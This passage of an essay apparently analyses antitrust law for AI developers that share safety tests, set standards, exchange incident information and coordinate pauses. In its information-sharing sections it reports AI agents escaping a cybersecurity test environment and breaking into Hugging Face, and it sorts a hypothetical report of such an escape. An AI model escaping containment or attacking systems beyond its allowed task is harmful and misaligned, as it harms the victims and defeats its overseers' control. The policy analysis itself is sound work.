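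The limits on testers must be set carefully because safety tests also reveal commercial strengths. An engineer who checks whether B's model can sabotage a computer system will notice how well it writes code, and will remember this afterwards. The six-month ban on product work addresses that problem but also restricts the work an employee may do. If the tested model goes on sale after two months and everyone can see how good it is, the ban should end then.

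### Who should do the testing

Direct testing between rivals becomes unwieldy as the group grows. If each of *n* developers tests all the others, they need *n*(*n* − 1) tests, which is 6 for three developers and 90 for ten. A shared laboratory that tests each developer's model once needs only 3 tests for three developers and 10 for ten. Each test between rivals also gives a competitor access to an unreleased model.

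A third-party laboratory shared by the developers can run the same tests on every model, which makes the results easier to compare, and it can keep each company's secrets from the others. It also has no product of its own to promote. However, it may depend on the developers for fees and access to their models, and may hesitate to report bad results if it needs its contract renewed. The developers can reduce this pressure by paying into a common fund and fixing the laboratory's term in advance, so that no company can dismiss it over an unwelcome result. They should also let it publish its methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents such evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, but an evaluation provides little evidence if the developer can suppress it.

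Public institutes do not need the developers' money, and they can draw on government secrets about nuclear or biological weapons that no company should have. They also have experience with unreleased models. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes ran separate but complementary tests on OpenAI's o1 and gave OpenAI their findings before the model came out, according to NIST, the US standards agency. OpenAI did not have to show the model to a competitor to have it tested.

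The main doubt about public institutes is whether they have the resources for increasingly complex tests. Some people involved in planning an industry standards body have this doubt about the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. OpenAI supports a stronger CAISI, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a network of national institutes that share methods and recognise trusted evidence. Governments can also make tests compulsory, in which case developers do not need an agreement with their rivals to hold them. Australia plans to require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, though Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet said which companies or models the law would cover.

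A common laboratory seems the best choice for most tests, provided that developers contribute their own test methods to it. The laboratory can then use much of what rivals have devised without giving them access to each other's models. Public institutes are better placed to test models for knowledge about weapons. Direct testing between rivals is worth the extra risk mainly when a developer has a valuable tool that it cannot lend to anyone else.

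### From shared tests to shared pass marks

Developers can use the same test and still disagree about which result is good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry tests whether models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Developers who adopt similar methods can compare results, and each can still decide for itself what to release. A shared pass mark limits that freedom. It can also affect companies that never agreed to it, if cloud providers, insurers or large customers refuse to deal with anyone who fails.

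The simplest way a pass mark can exclude a small developer is through the cost of certification. Suppose certification costs $4 million per model and every developer releases four models a year, for an annual bill of $16 million. A company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.08% of them on certification, while a start-up with sales of $40 million would spend 40%. The start-up would also have to wait if only a few laboratories could certify models and the large developers had booked them for months.

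A test can also favor the models of the developer that wrote it. OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes with every model in the 2025 exercise, but more often with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It tended to misjudge polite or indirect refusals, as when a model declined to help a landlord discriminate and offered advice on fair screening instead. Such errors only made a chart misleading in 2025, but they could block a model's sale if it had to reach a pass mark. If a model responds safely to 97% of dangerous requests, the pass mark is 95%, and the grader wrongly fails 3% of the safe responses, the model scores 94.1% and its developer cannot sell it.

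Developers of open-weight models face a different obstacle. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add filters to help the model pass and keep them switched on, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters. If the standard requires safeguards that users cannot remove, open-weight developers may be unable to comply, however much they spend. Such a requirement could be a fair response to a real danger, but it would also protect the large developers from some of their cheapest competitors. A court or authority would have to judge whether the evidence of danger justifies the requirement.

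### What went wrong in *Allied Tube*

The steel interests that packed the 1980 vote on plastic conduit spent more than $100,000 to enroll their 230 recruits in the fire protection association and get them to its meeting. Some recruits worked in parts of the steel business unrelated to electrical products, and one was a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how and when to vote.

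Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board. The board rejected the appeal because the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them. A jury later awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before trebling, for the business it lost because the code left out its product. The award excluded losses from governments adopting the code as law. The code influenced buyers enough to cause the $3.8 million in losses without legal force, and an AI standard might have a similar effect if cloud providers insisted on it.

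The Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and if the procedure keeps members with an economic interest in excluding a product from biasing the result. A steel company could present accurate evidence about toxic fumes and argue its case vigorously, but it could not fill the meeting with people who shared its interest in keeping plastic out. A large AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it filled a committee with its own staff, its suppliers and researchers it funds.

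### Open membership, published methods and appeals

Open membership lets small developers object to a threshold before it takes effect, but it also let the steel group pack the fire protection association's meeting, since anyone who paid could join. A standards body therefore also has to balance the votes. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, has long held that no single interest group should have more than a third of the seats on a safety standards committee. An AI body could apply this limit to large developers as a group and reserve other seats for small developers, customers and independent experts. It should also pay the expenses of members who could not otherwise attend.

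Published methods let a small developer test its own model before paying for certification, and let outsiders check whether a threshold is related to danger. But developers could train their models on published questions, and the models could then pass without being any safer. The body can keep the test questions secret while publishing the method, some examples and its reasons for the pass mark. If a developer fails, the body should also give it the full record of its own test. OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes only by reading many responses, and a start-up could not challenge such mistakes without seeing the responses.

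The panel that hears an appeal has to examine whether the result is right. Indian Head's appeal failed because the board asked only whether anyone had broken the rules. The panel should not include competitors of the appealing developer, and it has to decide quickly. If an appeal takes four months and developers replace their models every six months, a successful appeal comes too late to save most of the model's sales.

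US courts have taken fair procedure seriously even when a federal law lets an industry regulate itself. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities firms, without giving the firms reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's legal power to regulate its members did not protect it from antitrust liability for acting this way.

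Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard normally stays outside Article 101(1) if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, everyone has access to the standard on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. A binding pass mark fails the last condition. Developers could instead publish every model's score, let customers decide what they will accept, and leave each company free to set a stricter limit for itself. This less restrictive alternative should work well for risks to the customers themselves. It works less well when a model mainly endangers other people, because a customer may buy a cheap model even if it helps criminals attack someone else. For those risks, a minimum set by law would be easier to defend than one set by the largest developers.

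### The planned standards authority

AI companies may soon create a body that could set shared pass marks. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that large AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people saying the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

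The companies modeled the proposed authority on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers remain unclear. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its disciplinary decisions. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but now plan to go ahead without it. A developer that believed the authority had treated it unfairly might then have no recourse except the courts.

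According to 李, the authority would decide which models need evaluation. The planners do not expect Meta and many developers of open models to join the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers will have little say in the rules. Being left out of the first round would save them some money, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could then choose the pass marks before their competitors had to meet them. The planners had not yet decided who could become a member. They should decide that, along with the voting rules and the right of appeal, before the authority sets its first threshold.

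## Exchanging safety and incident information

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the incident report OpenAI published in August, the company found on 20 July that the intruders were probably its own agents, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity test. METR investigated separately and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

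Other developers run similar agents in similar test environments, so they needed to know how the agents in this incident got out. But a full account could have revealed how capable OpenAI's newest models were and how much the incident had delayed those models. Rivals who want to warn each other need rules for sharing warnings without disclosing commercial plans.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

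The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 is the main attempt at such rules. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it had six members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the exchange is voluntary, only members can take part, and it covers three kinds of information:

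- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as people who try to break into or manipulate a model, and the technical signs of their attacks;
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in making weapons, attacking computers or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, safety evaluations and plans for responding to incidents. A member may use a rival's list of jailbreaks to strengthen its own filters, but not a report about a rival's autonomous agents to plan its next product. The boundary is less clear in training, because members may use the information to create training data that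 corrects known safety gaps, and a model trained on that data could also become more attractive to customers.

By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum says this made their models and systems safer, but it gives no figures for how many flaws they fixed or how quickly. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that misused a rival's report would face a penalty.

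The July attack shows a practical limit of an exchange between members, because the victim, Hugging Face, was not a member. If Hugging Face had sent the network addresses and commands it found to every large developer, each could have searched its own records for them, and OpenAI might have recognised its agents sooner. The Forum plans to try the exchange with non-members, but starting with other frontier developers would still leave out many potential victims.

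The Forum distinguishes this voluntary exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government body. It argues that sharing information with rivals should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. This argument is sensible for near misses, which companies might otherwise keep to themselves, but it would be a poor reason to keep a break-in at another company from the authorities. A written justification should therefore state that the exchange does not replace any report required by law.

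### Detecting copied models

Companies also use the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, where safety and commercial interests are hard to separate. In adversarial distillation, someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers, against the developer's wishes. According to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, which cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways to detect this, and were mainly concerned about Chinese developers.

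The developers have a safety argument for acting jointly against copying, because a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. They also have a lot of money at stake. According to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, distillation can greatly reduce operating costs and accelerate price competition. Each developer may defend its own model against copying, but a court would look more closely at three rivals that jointly keep out a cheaper competitor.

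The developers can reduce the risk by sharing patterns of behavior instead of customers' names. For instance, A might tell B that copiers open hundreds of accounts with similar payment details and send nearly identical questions around the clock. B can look for that pattern and decide for itself whom to block. If A and B instead kept a shared list of customers to refuse, they would come much closer to a boycott.

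The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in May 2026 that ambiguity about what companies may legally share can undermine their information exchanges.

### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

American companies had similar doubts about warning each other of cyberattacks long before AI developers did. The Justice Department and the FTC responded in 2014 with their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. They said they would consider why companies exchange information, what kind they exchange, and whether the exchange is likely to harm competition.

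Technical warnings do well on all of these points. A threat signature, for example, is a string of data that identifies a particular piece of malicious software. A company that receives one can search its systems and block the attack without learning anything about the sender's prices, output or business plans.

The agencies based their view partly on the one cybersecurity exchange that the Justice Department had reviewed. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation, proposed that energy companies exchange good practices and information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps, at a later stage, warnings of attacks in progress. Under its plan, participants could not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. The department said it did not intend to challenge the plan, and added that the exchange could benefit competition if it made security cheaper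 and consumers shared the savings.

The 2014 statement is still an influential model, and the current head of the Antitrust Division alluded to it in September 2026, when the department was considering new guidance. But much of the statement's reasoning comes from the guidelines on competitor collaboration that the agencies withdrew in December 2024, so a developer that relies on it is assuming the agencies will keep thinking the same way.

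Congress gave companies firmer protection in the antitrust exemption of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the U.S. Code, companies may exchange information about a threat and help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate it, so OpenAI's rivals could have lent it investigators after the July attack. The exemption applies only to threats to an information system or to the information on it. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning".

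This wording fits some AI risks much better than others. The exemption would easily cover signs of the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents broke into computer systems. A jailbreak that lets a stranger read a user's private files would probably qualify too. But a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent endangers people without necessarily threatening any information system. Distillation is also a doubtful case. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service, so the exemption might cover copiers who use stolen passwords but not those who pay for accounts.

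In early December 2026 the Act is in force, but its current extension ends on 11 December, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. Congress wrote the Act to expire on 30 September 2025 and has since extended it for short periods. It lapsed briefly during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would keep the Act in force through 2035.

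The long-term renewal has stalled in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants it to include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a Senate vote on a large bill that could combine government funding with the defence bill, but senators were still negotiating, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026).

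If the Act lapses again, it will still protect exchanges made while it was in force. Later exchanges would not be exempt, though many would still be lawful under the rule of reason. Developers should therefore design an exchange they could defend without the Act. They need to do this for Europe anyway, because an American exemption does not bind the European Commission.

### Why capabilities and release dates are different

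A warning about an attack helps the recipient protect itself, while a release date mainly lets it compete less hard. Suppose developer A charges ten million subscribers $20 a month and plans to cut the price to $15 before developer B launches a better model. If A learns privately that B's launch will be three months late, it can delay the price cut by three months. A's subscribers would then pay $150 million more without any improvement in safety.

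A might use the extra three months for safety tests, since evidence that a rival is waiting can persuade a developer to wait too. But it could equally use the delay to protect its profits, and nothing in the exchange makes it choose the tests. If the companies want a rival's delay to lead to more testing, they are considering a coordinated pause and have to justify it as one.

Information about capabilities is harder to classify. Developers may need to know that a new model can find weaknesses in hospital computers, because their own next models may soon be able to do the same. But that ability also makes a model better at writing and repairing software, which customers pay for. The energy companies' plan of 2000, which the Justice Department approved, avoided this problem by prohibiting discussion of future product innovation. The Forum's agreement goes further than that plan because it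 covers capabilities of concern. Mondaq treats discussions of capabilities and training investment as legally riskier than reports of vulnerabilities and malicious uses.

The safety benefit is also less certain, because a developer that learns it is behind may take more risks, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race. It would be safer to share the test that revealed the ability, without the rival's score, so that every developer can run the test on its own models.

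### Sorting an incident report

Suppose developer A's agents escape a test environment and break into another company, much as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A's engineers write a full internal report, and A then has to decide what to tell its rivals. The table sorts ten items the report might contain.

| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents got out | Share | Other test environments may have the same weakness |
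| Network addresses and commands the agents used | Share | Others can search their records and block similar attacks |
| The fix | Share | Others can apply it without knowing A's plans |
| An unrepaired flaw in software that many developers use | Share through an intermediary | The software's maker needs time to repair it before the details spread |
| Names of the companies the agents attacked | Share through an intermediary | The victims need a warning at once, but A's rivals could treat the list as sales leads |
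| A's near misses over the past year | Share through an intermediary, in a combined total | The total shows how common the problem is, while A's own figure could reveal how much it is testing |
| The unreleased model's score in a hacking test | Share through an intermediary, as a general warning | Others may need to prepare for this ability, but the score would show how good A's next product is |
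| Model size and the computing power used to train it | Withhold | They reveal A's costs and strategy |
| Training schedule, including any halt | Withhold | Rivals could predict when A's next model will be ready |
| Launch date | Withhold | Rivals could time their own launches and price changes |

Some of these decisions depend on the facts of the incident. If the failure occurs only in very large models, rivals need to know that size matters, but A can say it saw the failure "only in our most capable models" without disclosing their size. If the unrepaired flaw is already letting agents attack other companies, the intermediary should warn everyone immediately.

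Engineers often put several of these items into one sentence, so A has to edit its report as well as sort it. An engineer might write:

> Agents on our new three-trillion-parameter model got out through the server that downloads software packages. We are rebuilding the server, so training stops until 20 August and the launch moves to November.

A could send its rivals this version:

> Agents with permission to run code got out through the server that downloads software packages. That server should be able to open outside connections only to addresses on an approved list.

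The second version is more useful to another safety team, since it includes the fix, and it says nothing about A's next model.

A may still announce publicly that it has stopped training, as OpenAI did. Customers then learn of the delay at the same time as competitors and can take it into account when they choose a supplier. If A sent a private message instead, only its competitors would learn of the delay.

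### Safeguards and what they cost

Developers can reduce the risk of an exchange by keeping the people who receive reports separate from those who set prices and launch dates. This is harder in an AI company than in most others because some fixes have to be made when training the next model. The safety team can give the training engineers the fix without telling them which rival discovered the problem. Senior managers' roles are harder to separate, since the same chief executive may read safety reports and approve launches. Senior managers should receive only the information they need for a safety decision.

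Aggregation hides each company's figures in a total, but it does not work if too few companies contribute. If companies A and B had 14 near misses between them and A had five, A can work out that B had nine. Even six companies may be too few if one of them had 30 of the 40 near misses, because the total is then mostly that company's figure.

In their 1996 guidelines for health care, the US antitrust agencies said they would not normally challenge a survey of hospital prices if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer protects anyone from a challenge, but AI developers could use them as a rule of thumb for sharing near-miss statistics.

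Developers should share signs of an attack within hours, without the three-month delay that applies to statistics. Old statistics can still show whether accidents are becoming more common, but a warning about an attack in July would be almost useless in October.

An independent intermediary can receive the full report, remove the sensitive parts and pass on the rest. It can also carry questions back to the sender in case heavy editing has removed something a safety team needs. The Frontier Model Forum could do some of this work, but its members fund it, and smaller developers might not trust it with their secrets. Using an intermediary also does not protect developers if they learn each other's launch dates from it and adjust their own.

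The companies' lawyers should review the rules before anyone shares anything. They can also approve a form in advance for urgent warnings, which could arrive too late if a lawyer had to approve each one. The form would have fields for the type of failure, the signs of attack and the fix. Companies can send a completed form at once, but a lawyer reviews any additional text first. A lawyer should also approve the agenda for meetings and attend them, because engineers can easily say too much there.

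### Project Glasswing

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic combined information exchange with restricted access to a model, which makes the project much more controversial than information exchange alone. In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave access to more than 40 companies that maintain important software and infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and JPMorganChase. The companies could use the model only to find and fix vulnerabilities, and they would share information and good practices with each other.

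Madhavi Singh argues in the competition-policy publication ProMarket that the project could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act in two ways. The exchange might lead 40 powerful companies to behave alike in the market. Their decision to exclude others might also count as a concerted refusal to deal, in which businesses jointly refuse to supply or cooperate with someone. For example, Google could use Mythos to secure its browser, while the makers of competing browsers could not. CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, had access that smaller security firms lacked.

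Singh also doubts the reason for the restriction. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous, but releasing it did not lead to the large-scale harms the company had warned of. Some critics think the secrecy around Mythos was partly marketing. It was also unclear how Anthropic chose the participants, since Meta and Oracle were not among them.

The security case for limited access is still fairly strong. A tool that finds weaknesses can help people exploit them as well as repair them. An attacker may need only one weakness, while the software's maker has to repair every serious one and get users to install the updates. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone at once, attackers could have started using it before many of the repairs were ready. When a participant repairs a free software library that thousands of companies use, the benefits also reach companies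 outside the group, including the participant's competitors.

That last argument does not cover software that only one company uses. If Google repairs a flaw in its own code, the repair does not help a competing browser, so Singh's objection about a head start is strongest for such software. Anthropic could answer much of that objection by admitting, on the same terms, smaller companies that maintain similar software.

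The legal question depends largely on who chose the participants. A company acting alone may generally choose whom to supply. If Anthropic selected the 40 companies itself, Singh's refusal-to-deal argument is weaker than if the participants had a say in excluding their competitors. Even a joint exclusion is not always illegal per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court reserved per se treatment largely for groups with market power or exclusive control of a resource that competitors need. Mythos might have been such a resource for as long as no other model could do the same work.

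The 2015 Act could protect the participants when they tell each other about a weakness in a browser or an operating system, but it does not permit a boycott. A written justification for Glasswing would therefore need separate arguments for sharing information and for restricting access. To justify the restriction, Anthropic could publish its criteria for admission and set a date on which it would either widen access or explain publicly why the danger remained.

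### What the Lantern assessment examined

Technology companies have had an information exchange assessed before launch, though it deals with a very different danger, online child sexual abuse. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against this abuse, launched the exchange, called Lantern, in November 2023. Participants such as Google, Meta, Discord, Roblox and Snap share signals, including usernames, email addresses and code words, about accounts that violate their rules on child abuse. Each company may see only part of what happens, because an abuser may meet a child in an online game and then move the conversation to another app.

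The coalition asked BSR, a responsible business consultancy, for a human rights impact assessment of the programme. BSR examined how the exchange could protect children and how it could harm users, for instance by intruding on their privacy or restricting the speech of innocent people. Under Lantern's rules, a signal is not proof of abuse, and each company must check the account against its own policies before acting.

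AI developers face a similar risk when they share information about suspected attackers or copiers. Suppose six developers share details of 10,000 suspicious accounts, and 2% of them belong to innocent people. If every developer blocks the accounts automatically, 200 innocent people lose access to all six services. If each developer checks the accounts itself and catches nine errors out of ten, it wrongly blocks about 20 people, most of whom can still use another service.

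BSR's assessment is a useful template for finding harms to people who never agreed to the exchange. It was not a competition assessment, so AI developers would also have to examine what their rivals could learn about prices, costs and future models, and whether smaller developers could join on fair terms.

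## Coordinated pauses in development or release

The most detailed plan for a coordinated pause is *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), which proposes that AI developers stop certain work whenever one of them finds through testing that a model is sufficiently dangerous. Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause that did not depend on any test.

### Test, pause, notify, investigate, resume

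Suppose developer A's new model can break into a bank's computers without human help. The scheme would then run as follows:

1. A or an outside auditor tests the model for dangerous abilities, and the model fails.
2. A stops training and releasing that model and others like it. It also restricts access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing research that could help others build one.
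3. A or a third party notifies developers B and C, which stop the same work on their own similar models.
4. A isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably while an outside body oversees the work.
5. The developers resume when the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

B and C have to stop because similar models may develop similar abilities, so one of them could be about to release a model as dangerous as the one A has just held back. The rule also gives each developer a reason to help its rivals with safety, since it must stop its own work when a rival fails. Alaga and Schuett admit that they have no empirical evidence for these benefits, because the scheme is new.

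Some of the restrictions go well beyond a delayed launch, and customers could lose access to a product they already use. Participants would also have to give up releasing open-weight frontier models, because a developer cannot restrict a model that people have downloaded. That restriction would apply even if no model ever failed a test, so it would need its own justification.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how bad a test result has to be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar to the one tested. If similarity depends on an unusual training method, perhaps one rival has to stop, but if it depends on size, every leading developer might. They also warn that a developer could trigger a pause dishonestly. A leader might exaggerate a danger to delay rivals about to overtake it, and a developer that was behind might do the same to catch up.

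### Four versions of the scheme

The same five steps can be enforced through public pressure, a contract, an auditor or a law. The legal risks described below are those under US law.

| Version | Who lets work resume | Legal exposure | How likely it is to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer for itself | Low, if each really decides alone | Weak, since only public pressure supports it |
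| Pausing agreement | The developers together | High, with a risk of per se illegality | Better, but a developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | An auditor under separate contracts with each developer | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still serious | Fairly good, because the auditor can see the models |
| Pausing required by law | A regulator | Low for whatever the law requires | Best, if the regulator enforces it |

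Public pressure is easy to overestimate. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing in a survey requires no sacrifice, and the public may have lost interest by the time a developer has to give up a profitable launch.

A contract can discourage defection by imposing a financial penalty. If a head start is worth $800 million to B, and the others have a 50% chance of noticing that B has broken the pause, the penalty has to exceed $1.6 billion to deter B. Few companies would sign such a contract, and a court would easily see that it limited B's freedom to compete.

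Alaga and Schuett prefer a mutual auditor, with which each developer contracts separately, to a direct agreement between developers. They expect the separate contracts to avoid the antitrust problem, but say they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less optimistic, because one developer's failed test would still stop another from producing. A law would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a binding rule are not conspiring. But legislatures work slowly, and developers may lobby for a rule that is too weak for the danger.

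The terms that bind developers to a pause also make the pause easy to prove. Suppose developers A, B and C sign a pausing agreement and a customer sues. The contract shows that B accepted a limit on its work. A's notice gives the date B learned of the failed test, and the records B kept for verification show that it stopped training the next day. The penalty clause shows that B was not free to back out.

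If two developers, A and B, drop the penalty for resuming early from their pause agreement, B can resume as soon as that looks profitable. A cannot tell whether B has stopped without verification, and B does not know that it should stop unless it receives notice. Removing every term a plaintiff could use against them would therefore leave only voluntary pausing. Leaving the terms unwritten would not help either, and the secrecy would look worse in court than written terms.

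### From Anthropic's June statement to the lawsuit

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. The Anthropic Institute had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. According to Felstead, it also wanted any pause to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

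The employees' petition followed in July. Its signatories included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but he now believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

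He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress, and proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone and called on governments to require it of other companies.
- Developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
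- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Limits agreed between developers raise the antitrust problem. According to Holland & Knight, they could cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints, so that a model that can exploit software weaknesses at a certain rate must pass alignment tests before its developer continues. Amodei recognised the legal difficulty and suggested that the government mediate the talks or issue a narrow waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that this request soon met resistance in Washington.

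Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

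Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action against the developers on 18 September in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Their main claim, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), is that the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced, and that subscriptions would be worth less as a result. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

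Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs also accept that AI may need to slow down for safety, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint. Their lawyers wrote that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted by CBS News. The Supreme Court gave essentially the same answer to the engineers in 1978.

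In early December 2026, the case was still at an early stage. The judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants, but that ruling did not settle whether the four companies had made an agreement.

### Whether the statements amount to an agreement

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. They quoted a chief executive's public statement that entering a neighbour's territory might be a good way to make "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Supreme Court found the complaint insufficient because each company could have had its own reasons not to expand. Subscribers who sue over an AI slowdown would also need to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.

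An older case is more helpful to anyone trying to prove an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price for films the chains had already shown. The distributors largely did as he asked. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them, without proof that they had spoken to each other, because each took part knowing that the others had received the same invitation.

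Like the Texas letter, Amodei's essay was an invitation that each rival knew the others were reading. But the letter demanded a particular price, which the distributors imposed. The essay did not set a date or a limit on computing power that rivals could simply agree to. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the other executives as endorsing "variations" of the proposal, which suggests that they did not all accept the same terms.

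OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators was the most definite in the exchange. Evaluators do not limit what a company makes or sells, and Holland & Knight point out that a company can admit them without coordinating with competitors. The statements about slowing down matter more to the subscribers' case, but they were much vaguer, and Musk's three-word statement did not commit SpaceXAI to any specific action.

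The subscribers' best lead may be the companies' private talks. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that it had been engaging with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Notes of those talks would make the subscribers' case far stronger if they mention release dates or limits on training, but may help the companies if they cover only test methods and incidents.

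The July petition is weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware says the AI companies signed it, but Axios reports that employees did, and an employee's signature does not normally bind the company. The petition also asked the government to act, and rivals may lawfully make such a request together. Meta's employees also signed, but the subscribers did not sue Meta.

Both sides can cite Amodei's request for a waiver. It suggests he thought the companies could not yet agree on limits, but also shows he knew such an agreement might be illegal. Altman's remark that OpenAI does not need to wait is also ambiguous. He might have meant joint limits, or only the evaluators that OpenAI could admit by itself.

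Anthropic's June statement carries a different risk, which is that regulators could treat it as an invitation to collude. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a public call that his company would end a price war if its only rival did the same. The rival did not accept, so the two had no agreement under Section 1. The FTC still brought a case under a separate law against unfair methods of competition, and Valassis settled. A conditional offer to pause differs from an offer to raise prices, but a developer cannot assume that its offer is safe just because it is public and nobody has replied.

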